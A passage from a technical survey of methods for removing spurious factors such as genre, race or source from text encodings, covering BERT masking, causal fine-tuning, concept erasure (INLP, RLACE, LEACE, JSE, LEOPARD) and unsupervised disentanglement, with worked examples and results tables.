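where q̄ is the classifier's average prediction over all texts. The first two terms measure how much better q predicts Z when it sees the encoding. The last is a divergence (Kullback–Leibler or Rényi) that grows as q departs from the true probabilities. To estimate it, Colombo and colleagues train another network to tell real pairs of encodings and factors from pairs in which q supplied the factor. This is again an approximation, and they accordingly call the result a surrogate rather than a strict bound.

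They used the same kind of tweets as Elazar and Goldberg, with race as the unwanted factor. Their method reduced a newly trained probe to chance level and lowered accuracy on the main task by about 5%. With an earlier upper bound, similar to that of Cheng and colleagues, the probe either still reached about 60%, with almost no loss on the main task, or fell to about 50%, with few useful features left. Adversarial training broke down when λ exceeded 5, and at a λ of only 0.01 in a text generation task with five restaurant categories.

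These tweets were balanced, so a correlation between race and the label cannot have caused the loss of accuracy. On correlated data, both kinds of bound would have the same conflict as the adversary, because they push mutual information to zero over all texts instead of within each label.

### Masks over a frozen BERT

Triplets avoid this conflict by comparing texts directly. Zhang and colleagues use them to look for separate encodings that already exist inside BERT. Each triplet contains a text x₀, a text x₁ that shares its main label but not its unwanted factor, and a text x₂ that shares its unwanted factor but not its main label. For a positive review of a drama, x₁ could be a positive review of a horror film and x₂ a negative review of a drama. The loss for the sentiment encoding is

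max( ‖h_Y(x₀) − h_Y(x₁)‖ − ‖h_Y(x₀) − h_Y(x₂)‖ + 2, 0 ).

The loss for the sentiment encoding is zero once the review with the same sentiment is closer than the review with the same genre by at least 2. The loss for the genre encoding is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

Zhang and colleagues never change BERT's weights. For each factor they learn a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that switches parts of the last six of BERT's twelve layers on or off. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the two variants of the method compute

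h′ = h (W ∘ M) or h′ = (h ∘ M) W,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The first variant masks individual weights, and the second masks the numbers that pass between layers. Running a text through BERT with the sentiment mask gives h_Y, and running it through with the genre mask gives h_Z. The full loss is

L = λ₁ L_triplet + λ₂ L_overlap + λ₃ L_class.

The overlap penalty is the number of positions where both masks are 1, averaged over the layers. The classification loss trains each encoding to predict its own label, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out when they have triplets but no labels.

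Ordinary training changes weights in small steps, which is impossible for a mask whose entries are either 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore store a continuous number for each entry and round it to 1 if it reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. They compute the gradient with respect to the rounded value and apply it to the stored number, a method called the straight-through estimator. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a stored value of 0.52 counts as 1. If an update lowers it to 0.49, the mask switches off that part of the network in the next step.

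**Accuracy and leakage.** Zhang and colleagues trained on the correlated film reviews of the worked example and tested on reviews with four equal groups. They built a second pair of datasets from tweets in the same proportions, with toxicity as the main label and the author's race as the unwanted factor. All figures are percentages, and chance level for leakage is 50%:

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Genre leakage | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
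|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| BERT with gradient reversal | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Autoencoder of John and colleagues, with BERT | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Masked hidden values | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |

Fine-tuning on the correlated tweets made race much easier to predict from BERT's representations than it was in the original model. Masking was as accurate as fine-tuning and leaked considerably less. The autoencoder leaked little about genre, but this doesn't count as a success because its encoding also predicted sentiment poorly. When Zhang and colleagues treated sentiment as the unwanted factor instead, gradient reversal came closer to masking, with a leakage of 75.5%, compared with 73.0% for masked weights and 79.0% for masked hidden values.

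Leakage stayed above chance in every case, which the losses help explain. The triplet loss only compares distances. If a change of sentiment moves h_Y by 10 units and a change of genre moves it by 3, the loss is max(3 − 10 + 2, 0) = 0, although a probe could still easily recover the genre from h_Y. The overlap penalty pushes the masks apart, but both encodings can still carry the same information, because they start from the same six unmasked layers and different weights can compute the same thing.

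**Worst-group accuracy.** Zhang and colleagues also varied the correlation between genre and sentiment in the training data. This table gives the accuracy on the worst of the four groups:

| Training reviews that go against the correlation | Fine-tuned | Gradient reversal | Masked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 76.8% | 80.5% |
| 50% (no correlation) | 86.0% | 87.0% | 85.3% |

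With the strong correlation, worst-group accuracy fell by about 17 points for fine-tuning and about 8 for masking. Masking was slightly worse than fine-tuning when there was no correlation. Small differences may not be reliable, because fine-tuned BERT averaged 84.3% over the four groups in this experiment but 87.5% in the main comparison, although the proportions were the same.

For the tweets, Zhang and colleagues compared error rates between Black and white authors, as equalized odds requires. The other models tended to overpredict toxicity in tweets by Black authors. With masking, the gaps between the two groups were smaller, in the share of toxic tweets the model flagged and in the share of harmless tweets it did not flag.

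Part of the improvement may come from the triplets rather than the masks. If x₀ is a random training review, it follows the correlation in 85% of triplets, and in those triplets x₁ and x₂ must both go against the correlation. About 62% of the reviews in the triplets then go against it, compared with 15% of the training set. Fine-tuned BERT was not trained on this higher share of rare reviews. Fine-tuning BERT on the same triplets would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison only for syntax and semantics.

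Zhang and colleagues describe the race labels as self-reported by the people who wrote the tweets, and credit them to Founta and colleagues' collection of 100,000 tweets. There is reason to doubt that the labels were self-reported. Founta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label abusive language and did not survey the people who wrote the tweets. Sap and colleagues, who studied the same collection, had to estimate dialect from the words. A leakage of 93% from single tweets is also easier to explain if the labels were derived from the wording. In that case, the probe measures how well an automatic estimate of dialect can be predicted from an encoding, and the fairness results concern dialect more than race.

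The researchers also set the correlations themselves. Among the original tweets, 43% of those by Black authors and 26% of those by white authors were toxic. In the training set, these shares were 85% and 15%. The test set removed the correlation but did not reverse it, and its texts came from the same sources as the training texts. The experiment isolates one kind of shift well, but it does not show how well masking works on text that differs in other ways.

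### Syntax and semantics

Nobody can label a sentence's meaning with a single number, but paraphrases provide pairs of sentences with the same meaning and different syntax. For their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues took sentences from a large paraphrase collection in which x₁ is a back-translation of x₀, made by translating it from English into Czech and back. To make x₂, they kept the function words of x₀, such as "the" and "by", and had BERT replace the content words one at a time. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" might become "The teacher helped the guard". Both steps are imperfect, since a back-translation often keeps much of the original syntax and a replacement word may be close in meaning to the old one.

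*A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presented VGVAE, a variational autoencoder that encodes meaning and syntax as two separate variables. During training, the model swaps the meaning variables of two paraphrases and has to reconstruct both sentences. The swap doesn't affect the reconstruction if these variables contain only what the paraphrases share, but any syntax stored in them leads to errors.

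Zhang and colleagues used four probing tasks. Two depend mostly on meaning: detecting whether a sentence contains a certain word, and judging how similar two sentences are. The other two test for the depth of the sentence's parse tree and its top-level constituents. The masked syntax encodings did better on the syntactic tasks than BERT's ordinary encodings, VGVAE and a BERT fine-tuned on the same triplets. As intended, they did much worse than ordinary BERT on the tasks about meaning. The semantic masks kept more of the upper layers, and the syntactic masks kept more of the lower ones. The probes show that the encodings differ in content, but none of the tasks involved a distribution shift, so they don't show that a classifier built on the semantic encoding would avoid relying on a shortcut such as word overlap.

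ParaBART, by Huang, Huang and Chang (2021), comes closer to such a test. The model receives a sentence and the parse tree of a paraphrase, and has to write the paraphrase. Because the tree supplies the syntax, the sentence's encoding only needs to carry the meaning. Huang and colleagues report that removing syntax made the encodings more robust to syntactic variation in later tasks that depend on meaning. A model can use similar syntax as a cue that two sentences mean the same, so an encoding without syntax has an advantage when that cue is misleading.

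### Causal fine-tuning

The methods described so far need labels for Z, or texts that differ in a known way. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a method, first presented in 2024, that needs neither. They assume that a hidden common cause links some features of the text to the label, and that the pretrained and fine-tuned models give two views of the same text that share only its stable content.

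The method encodes each text with a frozen copy of BERT, giving r₀, and with the copy under training, giving r₁. It then learns a stable part c by minimising

‖ p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁) ‖² − H( p(c | r₀) ) − H( p(c | r₁) ).

The first term makes the two copies agree on c. The entropy terms prevent the trivial solution in which c is the same for every text. A further part, φ, summarises low-level features from BERT's first layer, where Yu and colleagues expect to find the cues that shift. To make a prediction, the model combines the text's own c with the φ of other texts in the batch and averages over 20 random shuffles:

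p(y | x) ≈ (1/20) Σ_k p(y | c, φ_k).

Shuffling breaks the link between a text's own surface features and its predicted label. Yu and colleagues use their causal graph as a guide for designing the loss, without claiming that language follows the graph or that c is the true cause of the label.

In one experiment, they inserted a source name such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into reviews, so that the source matched the sentiment in 90% of the training data. The table gives F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when the classes are balanced:

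| Model | Source matches in 90% of test reviews | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Causal fine-tuning without shuffling | 90.0 | 52.7 | 15.1 |
| Causal fine-tuning with two identical views | 91.2 | 64.4 | 37.2 |

Weight averaging is a general technique that averages the model's weights from several points in training and does not separate factors. When the correlation reversed, causal fine-tuning beat it by less than two points and still did no better than chance. The last two rows show that the shuffling and the frozen copy both matter.

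In another experiment, Yu and colleagues attached the cue to very common words, as Veitch and colleagues had done. Weight averaging did better than causal fine-tuning at every level of shift, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on Yelp when the cue matched in only 10% of cases. On Amazon reviews, causal fine-tuning scored higher when they made the cue four times as strong (42.4 against 41.2), but the two were level at eight times the strength.

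The method's weak point is its assumption that the two copies of BERT share only stable content. BERT can recognise the word "amazon" before any fine-tuning, so both copies can encode it, and the loss for c does not prevent c from encoding it too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes more like standard fine-tuning when the two views encode the cue in the same way.

Related work applies causal ideas to larger models. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, split a prediction into two steps, estimating the events in a question and intervening on them. With 100 training examples, language models of about 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed both ordinarily fine-tuned models and larger models on two reasoning benchmarks, including on out-of-distribution questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal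 of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that removes a correlation learned during fine-tuning but keeps the underlying factors, and reports better results than earlier methods. Keeping the factors makes the method suitable for features that a model needs, such as negation.

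## Erasing a factor from an encoding that already exists

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of computing power, and many developers cannot change the model that produces their encodings. Concept erasure works on the finished encodings instead. A developer collects texts labelled for the unwanted factor Z, estimates which directions in the encoding carry Z, and removes them. The developer then trains a new classification layer to predict the main label Y from what remains.

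### Projection

Let v be a direction in the encoding, written as a vector of length 1. The projection

h′ = h − (v · h) v

subtracts from h its component along v, so that all texts have the same value, zero, in that direction. To remove several directions at right angles to each other, one makes them the columns of a matrix V and computes h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h.

Suppose that a review's encoding has only two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for genre, and that the film reviews of the worked example look like this:

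| Review | Share of training data | Encoding | After removing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, drama | 42.5% | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Negative, horror | 42.5% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Negative, drama | 7.5% | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Positive, horror | 7.5% | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |

The encoding separates sentiment and genre perfectly, so removing the direction (0, 1) leaves exactly the sentiment. This works only because we know which direction encodes genre. With a real encoding, we have to estimate that direction from labelled texts, and the three best-known methods do this differently.

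**INLP** (iterative nullspace projection), which Joshi and colleagues used, removes one probe direction after another until a new linear probe can no longer predict Z. It sets no limit on the number of directions removed.

**RLACE** (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) trains the projection against a linear adversary trained to predict Z, so the result depends on how well the training works. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) could not get RLACE to converge on 2,500-pixel images until they compressed each image to 500 numbers.

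**LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) needs no training, because a formula gives the answer. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, describe it as the solution to a problem with one goal and one constraint: change the encodings as little as possible, measured by E ‖h′ − h‖², so that h′ has zero covariance with Z. If Z has two values, the solution is

h′ = h − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c],

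where μ is the average encoding, Σ the covariance matrix of the encodings, and c the covariance between the encoding and Z. This removes a single dimension. Afterwards the average encoding is the same for both values of Z. This condition is necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, which means that no linear classifier can predict Z with a lower loss than a classifier that ignores the encoding.

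In the example, with drama coded as 1 and horror as −1, c is (0.7, 1.3). LEACE moves the positive dramas to (0.3, −0.3), the negative dramas to (−1.7, 1.7), and the horror reviews to the same two points with the signs reversed. The average drama review and the average horror review are now both at (0, 0), so logistic regression trained to predict the genre learns weights of zero.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. The four kinds of review still lie at four different points, so a small neural network could identify the genre of every review. Holstege and colleagues note that this matters less when a single linear layer makes a binary prediction from the encoding, because that layer cannot use nonlinear information.

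In the example, the first number still has the right sign for sentiment after erasure, but as a side effect it is only 0.3 for a positive drama review, compared with 1.7 for a positive horror review. If the encoding is somewhat noisy, a classifier would make most of its mistakes on the common kinds of review.

### Why a probe picks up more than its factor

A probe for genre can lower its error by using sentiment, because the two are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a linear probe may use sentiment even when genre alone gives perfect accuracy and the encoding stores the two separately.

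Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. In the example, a probe that uses only the genre number has a margin of 1, set by the common reviews at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Now tilt the probe's direction by an angle θ towards sentiment. The distance of the common reviews from the boundary becomes

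cos θ + sin θ.

For a small angle θ, the cosine falls by about θ²/2 while the sine rises by about θ, so the margin grows. At 10 degrees it is 1.16. The rare reviews move closer to the boundary, but they start 3 away from it and stay farther away than the other reviews until 45 degrees. The margin is largest at that angle, where all four kinds of review are 1.41 from the boundary. The resulting probe gives sentiment and genre equal weight.

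Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the main-task features also separate the two values of Z among the texts closest to the clean probe's boundary. When the encoding represents Z with a single number, this condition is also necessary. A correlation makes the condition easy to meet, because a large group is more likely than a small one to contain borderline cases.

INLP then removes the direction the probe found, which in the example is (1, 1) scaled to length 1. Both common kinds of review land on (0, 0), the negative dramas on (−2, 2) and the positive horror reviews on (2, −2). Before the erasure, a classifier that used only the first number was right about every review. Now it has no information about 85% of them. The remaining direction still shows the genre of the rare reviews, so a second step removes that too, which leaves every review at (0, 0).

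Kumar and colleagues prove both effects in general. The first step mixes the two kinds of feature in a way that later projections cannot undo. If the probe uses only main-task features, the step instead damages those and leaves Z untouched. Each further step shrinks the encoding, and enough steps can destroy all the information in it. Mixing can also make a fair classifier unfair. In their example, a classifier predicts people's professions without using their gender, but after one projection it gives different answers for two people of the same profession and different genders.

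With the roles of Y and Z swapped, the same proof shows that a classifier for the main label Y (sentiment) may use Z (genre) even though it does not need it. This happens if the reviews closest to the sentiment boundary follow the usual pattern of positive dramas and negative horror films, because using genre then widens the margin.

**Adversarial removal.** Training an encoder against an adversary has a related problem. Kumar and colleagues add a trainable linear layer to a frozen, perfectly separated encoding and compare a version that removes Z with one that keeps some of it. They prove that the second version can give the main classifier a larger margin without making the adversary more accurate, so the adversary's accuracy cannot be used to distinguish the two. Under further assumptions about the texts nearest the boundaries, the version that keeps some of Z also scores better on the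 combined training objective.

### Testing erasure on classifiers that need none

The proofs assume a frozen encoder, linear layers and max-margin training. Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments, for which they mostly used a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Their main test is simple. They trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of Z, so that Z could not help. Erasing Z should then change nothing. They applied INLP to the encodings, using data in which they varied how often Y and Z agreed, and kept the original classification layer:

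| Main task | Unwanted factor | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the premise contradict the hypothesis? (MNLI) | Negation words | Chance level, unless the factors were uncorrelated |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless the factors were uncorrelated |
| Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, unless the factors were uncorrelated |
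| Does the sentence contain a number word? (synthetic) | Sentence length | 50% in every case |

On the synthetic task, each factor could be predicted perfectly from its own features, and accuracy collapsed faster when the correlation was stronger. Negation is part of the meaning in inference, but this cannot explain the collapse on MNLI, because accuracy did not collapse when negation was uncorrelated with the label.

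A developer would normally stop before the classifier collapses, for example when its accuracy begins to drop. But stopping early can leave the classifier more dependent on Z than it was at the start. On the synthetic task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh step. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

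These results weaken the case for using erasure to test whether a model relies on a property, because accuracy fell even though the classifiers had not used the property. They also suggest a second reason why BERT lost 15 points on MNLI when Ravuru and Srivastava erased word overlap and negation with LEACE. Those features also correlate with the label, so erasing them may have removed other useful information. This probably explains less of the harm that Joshi and colleagues found from erasing word overlap, because they had first made overlap independent of the label.

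For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues compared accuracy on the combinations of Y and Z that go against the correlation. Their spuriousness score is

| 1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier) |,

with both accuracies measured on those rare combinations. If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, where the researchers could change sentence length directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of such changes on the predictions.

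Adversarial training lowered the score on MNLI but left it well above zero. On both tweet tasks, it did not significantly improve on standard training. On the synthetic task, it produced a nonzero score, while standard training scored zero. When applied to a clean classifier, adversarial training made it depend on the unwanted factor.

On MNLI, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which Y and Z agreed, not to 50%. Even a perfect encoding would give this result, because Z can be guessed from the main label at that rate, but an encoding that still contains Z can give it too. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend judging an erasure method by its effect on a clean classifier and by the spuriousness score, rather than by leakage. They conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways.

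### Estimating both factors at once

Holstege and colleagues accept the diagnosis and try to repair the method. If a probe for Z drifts towards main-task features, one can estimate the main-task directions at the same time and forbid the overlap. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), assumes that the directions for Y and those for Z are at right angles. It trains two logistic regressions together, one for each factor, and minimises the sum of their losses subject to

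w_Y · w_Z = 0.

In the film example, tilting the genre direction towards sentiment now forces the sentiment direction to tilt as well. For the common reviews, this raises the genre probe's margin to cos θ + sin θ but lowers the sentiment probe's margin to cos θ − sin θ.

Each factor may occupy several directions, so the algorithm has two loops:

1. Fit both regressions, which gives one direction for Y and one for Z.
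2. If the Y direction passes the two tests below, remove it from a working copy of the encodings and fit again. Continue until no Y direction passes.
3. Test the Z direction from the last fit, which is now at right angles to all the Y directions found. If it passes, remove it from the encodings and start again at step 1.
4. When a Z direction fails, stop. Remove all the accepted Z directions from the original encodings and train a linear classifier on the result.

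A Z direction must predict Z better than always guessing the more common value would, and better than it predicts Y. A Y direction must pass the same two tests with the roles reversed. INLP already uses a version of the first test. The second is new, and it prevents the algorithm from removing a direction that mostly carries the main label.

Both tests compare average losses on held-out data at the 5% significance level, weighting the four combinations of Y and Z equally. Without equal weighting, if 90% of the reviews followed the correlation, a genre direction would predict sentiment almost as well as it predicts genre, because only the rare combinations would show the difference. The second test can also go wrong if one factor is much easier to predict than the other, so Holstege and colleagues allow an adjustable offset in the comparison.

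**Results.** They trained on correlated data and tested on data without the correlation. The artificial encodings had 20 numbers, one for each factor and 18 of noise. The image tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the unwanted factor, and blond from other hair, with the person's sex as the unwanted factor. For MNLI, they added "!!" to the second sentence, as Joshi and colleagues had done, and erased it from the encodings of a fine-tuned BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The correlation between the artificial features was 0.9, and for the other data the heading gives the share of training examples in which the factors matched:

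| Method | Artificial (0.9) | Birds (90%) | Hair (90%) | MNLI (80%) | MNLI (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 68.4 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 47.1 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| RLACE | 52.3 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| LEACE | 51.0 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 80.3 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 63.4 |

JSE did far better than the other three methods on the artificial data and the images. On the artificial data and the bird photographs, those three did worse than no erasure. On text, JSE was about level with LEACE and RLACE, though LEACE was about four points ahead at the strongest correlation.

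The errors of LEACE and JSE on MNLI were very different, however. With 90% agreement in training, the average accuracies on the two common and the two rare combinations were:

| Method | Common combinations | Rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.6 | 51.9 |
| LEACE | 68.7 | 91.0 |
| JSE | 91.1 | 68.7 |

Neither classifier ignores the "!!". JSE left part of the shortcut in place, while LEACE overcorrected, as in the film example, where it moved the common reviews close to the boundary. If the accuracy within each group stayed the same, the LEACE classifier would score about 71% on data like the training data and 89% after a complete reversal of the correlation. The JSE classifier would score about 89% and 71% respectively. Both would average about 80% if the correlation disappeared, so which error is preferable depends on the expected shift.

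Holstege and colleagues also repeated the test with BERT trained on pairs without "!!", applying each eraser after fitting it to data that contained "!!". Only JSE caused no loss of accuracy. The other methods reduced accuracy more when the correlation in the data used to fit them was stronger.

They suspect that JSE does worse on the ordinary fine-tuned BERT because fine-tuning makes the two factors overlap in the encoding. If so, erasure after training cannot fully replace training that keeps the factors apart. They cite the masks of Zhang and colleagues as an example of such training. The right-angle assumption seems less critical, because JSE did only slightly worse and still beat the other erasers when they set the angle between the two artificial directions to 75 degrees.

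JSE separates the factors poorly when there are few examples and the correlation is strong, whereas INLP gets worse with more data. A larger sample makes it easier to detect that main-task features predict Z, and INLP then removes those features.

In their appendices, Holstege and colleagues compare JSE with methods that reweight the training examples, applying each method only to the last layer. They describe JSE as comparable or better except under very strong correlations. This matches the bird results at 90% agreement, where weighting the four groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6%, against 87.8% for JSE. But on MNLI the same weighting reached 73.9% at 80% agreement and 68.8% at 90%, three and five points better than JSE. At 95% agreement, it also beat JSE by three points on the birds and five on hair colour. Erasure has an advantage when labels for Z are scarce, because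 the directions can be estimated from a small labelled set and the classifier then trained on all the data. With 500 such labels for the hair task, JSE did better on average than group weighting.

### Erasing the source of a document

LEACE has worked well for comparing documents. Search and clustering programs often treat two texts as related if their encodings are close, but the distance can reflect where a text comes from more than what it is about. Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase each document's source or language from the encodings of ten language models.

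In one test, they searched a collection of Swiss court summaries for the French counterpart of a German summary, and vice versa. With one multilingual model, the nearest document was the right one in 18% of cases before erasure and 75% after. For German and Italian, a larger version of the model improved from 18% to 83%. In another test, they clustered newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders by topic. Erasing the source improved the clusters for all ten models. For one model, the share of documents that belonged to the main topic of their cluster rose from 33% to 48%.

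To check for damage, Fan and colleagues fitted erasers to two of their collections and applied them to other texts. They tested two models on legal search, news search and eight benchmarks of sentence similarity, and average performance did not fall. An older technique, which erases the main direction of variation instead, strongly degraded performance on the same kind of benchmark.

This is good evidence that removing one direction leaves the rest of an encoding usable, but it does not address Kumar and colleagues' concern about information that correlates with Z in the data used to fit the eraser. In the court data, many cases appeared in both languages, so language was a poor predictor of content and a probe was unlikely to confuse the two. Fan and colleagues point out that LEACE may distort content that depends on the erased factor.

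They also found that erasure helped most where a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the encodings (a correlation of 0.79). Language is one factor that dominates encodings in this way. Erasure did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a few articles. An earlier study that erased language for multilingual search had mixed results.

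### Nonlinear erasure

To stop nonlinear classifiers too, it is not enough to equalise the average encodings. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of encodings the same for every value of Z. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions. For a factor with two values it minimises

γ ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²(Ph given Z = 0, Ph given Z = 1).

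The first term, weighted by γ, keeps the columns of U at right angles and at length 1. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, computed on the encodings rather than on the predictions, as Veitch and colleagues did. With the similarity measure Saillenfest and Lemberger use, this discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could recover Z. In practice the term does not reach zero, and it removes strong linear signals poorly, so a "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first.

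They tested the method on biographies, with occupation as the main label and gender as the unwanted factor, and on tweets, with sentiment as the main label and dialect as the unwanted factor. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the encodings. The probes and the main classifiers are nonlinear, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | Gender leakage | Occupation accuracy | Dialect leakage | Sentiment accuracy |
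|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | – | – | 57.2 | 70.2 |

Chance level is 53.5% for gender and 50% for dialect. Gender almost disappears from the encoded biographies, but so does much of the information about occupation. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because men and women are unevenly distributed across the 28 occupations and the method makes the encoding independent of gender over all texts. It cannot do this within each occupation instead, because it is designed for cases where the main task is not known in advance.

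The tweets were balanced, so their loss must have another cause. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute it to the linear projection. If the encoding stores dialect nonlinearly, the projection has to remove many dimensions, which also removes other information. FaRM and KRaM do better here because they can transform the encoding nonlinearly.

A developer can choose a milder erasure by adjusting the number of dimensions. With 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70%. The typical gap between women and men in the share whose occupation the classifier recognised fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.84 to 0.13. These tests measured fairness on data like the training data, so they do not show how the classifiers would perform after a correlation shift.

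### Directions from descriptions

Another option is to erase the factor without training a probe, which may be unreliable. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write prompts that describe the unwanted factor and use their encodings as fixed reference points, or prototypes. Their method, PRIFT, then applies a projection that removes each text's deviation towards the unwanted factor and is meant to preserve the rest of its meaning. It can use true labels for Z or infer the factor without them.

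On the toxicity task of CivilComments, PRIFT improved worst-group accuracy by over 20% compared with standard training. Gao and colleagues also report better results than the strongest earlier methods on four text classification benchmarks. A correlation in the labelled training data tilts a probe towards the main label, but it is less likely to tilt the reference points because they come from descriptions. The reference points may still reflect associations that the language model learned from general text, such as one between the name of a religious group and hostile language.

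## Separating factors without labels for them

Nearly all the methods described so far need someone to name the unwanted factor first, through labels, word lists, matched texts or a written description. A developer who has not noticed a shortcut cannot provide any of these. A method that could split an encoding into its factors without this information would help, because the developer would only have to decide which factors the classifier may use.

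### The impossibility result

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee this from the data alone. The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose that s₁ is how positive a review is and s₂ is how formal its language is, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new numbers by rotating the pair through 45 degrees:

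a = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

An encoding of a and b is entangled, since a change in either factor changes both numbers. But a and b also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. The original factors can be calculated from them, because s₁ = (a + b)/√2 and s₂ = (b − a)/√2. So any process that produces reviews from s₁ and s₂ can be rewritten as one that produces the same reviews from a and b. The reviews alone are therefore not enough to determine which pair is the right one.

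The proof extends this to any number of independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions. It replaces each factor with its percentile and converts the percentiles into normally distributed scores. It then rotates the scores so that each new score mixes all the old ones, and reverses the first two steps. The resulting factors have the same distribution as the original ones.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods that try to disentangle factors without labels. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled encodings reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

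Under the theorem, a method can still succeed if its assumptions happen to fit the data. One such assumption is a known relation between examples, as with the paraphrases and triplets described earlier. Another is that the encoding is a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed. A classical result guarantees that such factors can be recovered, because rotating them changes their joint distribution.

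Labels for the main task are not enough to separate out an unwanted factor that matches them perfectly. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that if every waterbird in the training photographs is on water and every landbird on land, the labels fit a bird classifier and a background classifier equally well. Only the broader class, "bird", indicates which one the developer wants. They use a model of images and text to steer bird-related information into one part of the encoding, then classify from that part alone. This method outperformed earlier ones on several image benchmarks, especially when some combinations of label and background were missing from the training data.

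### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders assume that a language model can represent a great many factors but that any one passage involves only a few of them. They take an encoding h from inside the model and compute a much longer list of numbers f, from which they reconstruct h:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E) and ĥ = W_D f + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_D, which has length 1, is that feature's direction in the encoding. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training loss as

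‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Training needs only a large amount of unlabelled general text.

The penalty is lower for some rotations than for others, so minimising it selects among them. Suppose that each of two independent factors equals 1 in 10% of texts and 0 in the rest. The sum of their absolute values averages 0.20. After a 45-degree rotation, the sum is 1.41 for every text that has at least one of the factors, and the average rises to 0.27, so the penalty is lower for the original factors.

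The preference for separate features can reverse when factors occur together. If "woman" and "nurse" have directions at right angles, encoding a female nurse with two features of strength 1 incurs a sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them incurs a penalty of only 1.41, so training favours a dictionary with a single feature for a common combination. Removing that feature would remove information about profession as well as gender.

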